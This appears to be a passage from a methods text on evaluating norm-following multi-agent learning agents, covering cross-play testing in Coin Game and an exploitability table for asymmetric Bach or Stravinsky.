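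Flexible agents should be tested with other kinds of partners as well as with each other. In the Coin Game table, two flexible agents scored 0.91, but a flexible agent in the second seat scored only 0.69 with a utilitarian partner. Testing flexible agents only with each other would have missed this. The tester should include inflexible counterparts for every norm and try each pairing in both seats. At least one counterpart should follow a norm that isn't on the agents' lists. For agents that know only how to go to one concert every time, this could be a partner that insists on taking turns. Another should cheat, to check that the agents still punish defection.

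To measure exploitability, the tester freezes an agent and trains a new counterpart to earn as much as possible against it. The next table shows the results we should expect for three kinds of player 1 in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, ignoring any rounds lost before the agents settle. The first two columns of figures are averages over two inflexible counterparts, one insisting on each concert.

| Player 1's agent | Waste | Player 1's payoff | Most that player 2 can earn | Exploitability, e₂ |
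|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on Bach | 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts both | 0% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Insists on Stravinsky | 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The agent that insists on Stravinsky is as exploitable as the flexible one and wastes half the surplus, so its principal has no reason to choose it. Which of the other two is better depends on the counterparts they will meet. If some counterparts insist on Stravinsky and the rest are flexible, player 1 earns more by accepting both norms when over a third insist, and more by insisting on Bach when fewer do. The tester should therefore publish separate results for each kind of counterpart, so that a principal can apply its own estimate of the mix.

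A low exploitability figure may only mean that the new counterpart learned badly. The tester should therefore train several counterparts from different seeds against each frozen agent and report the highest payoff any of them earned, along with what the frozen agent earned in the same games.
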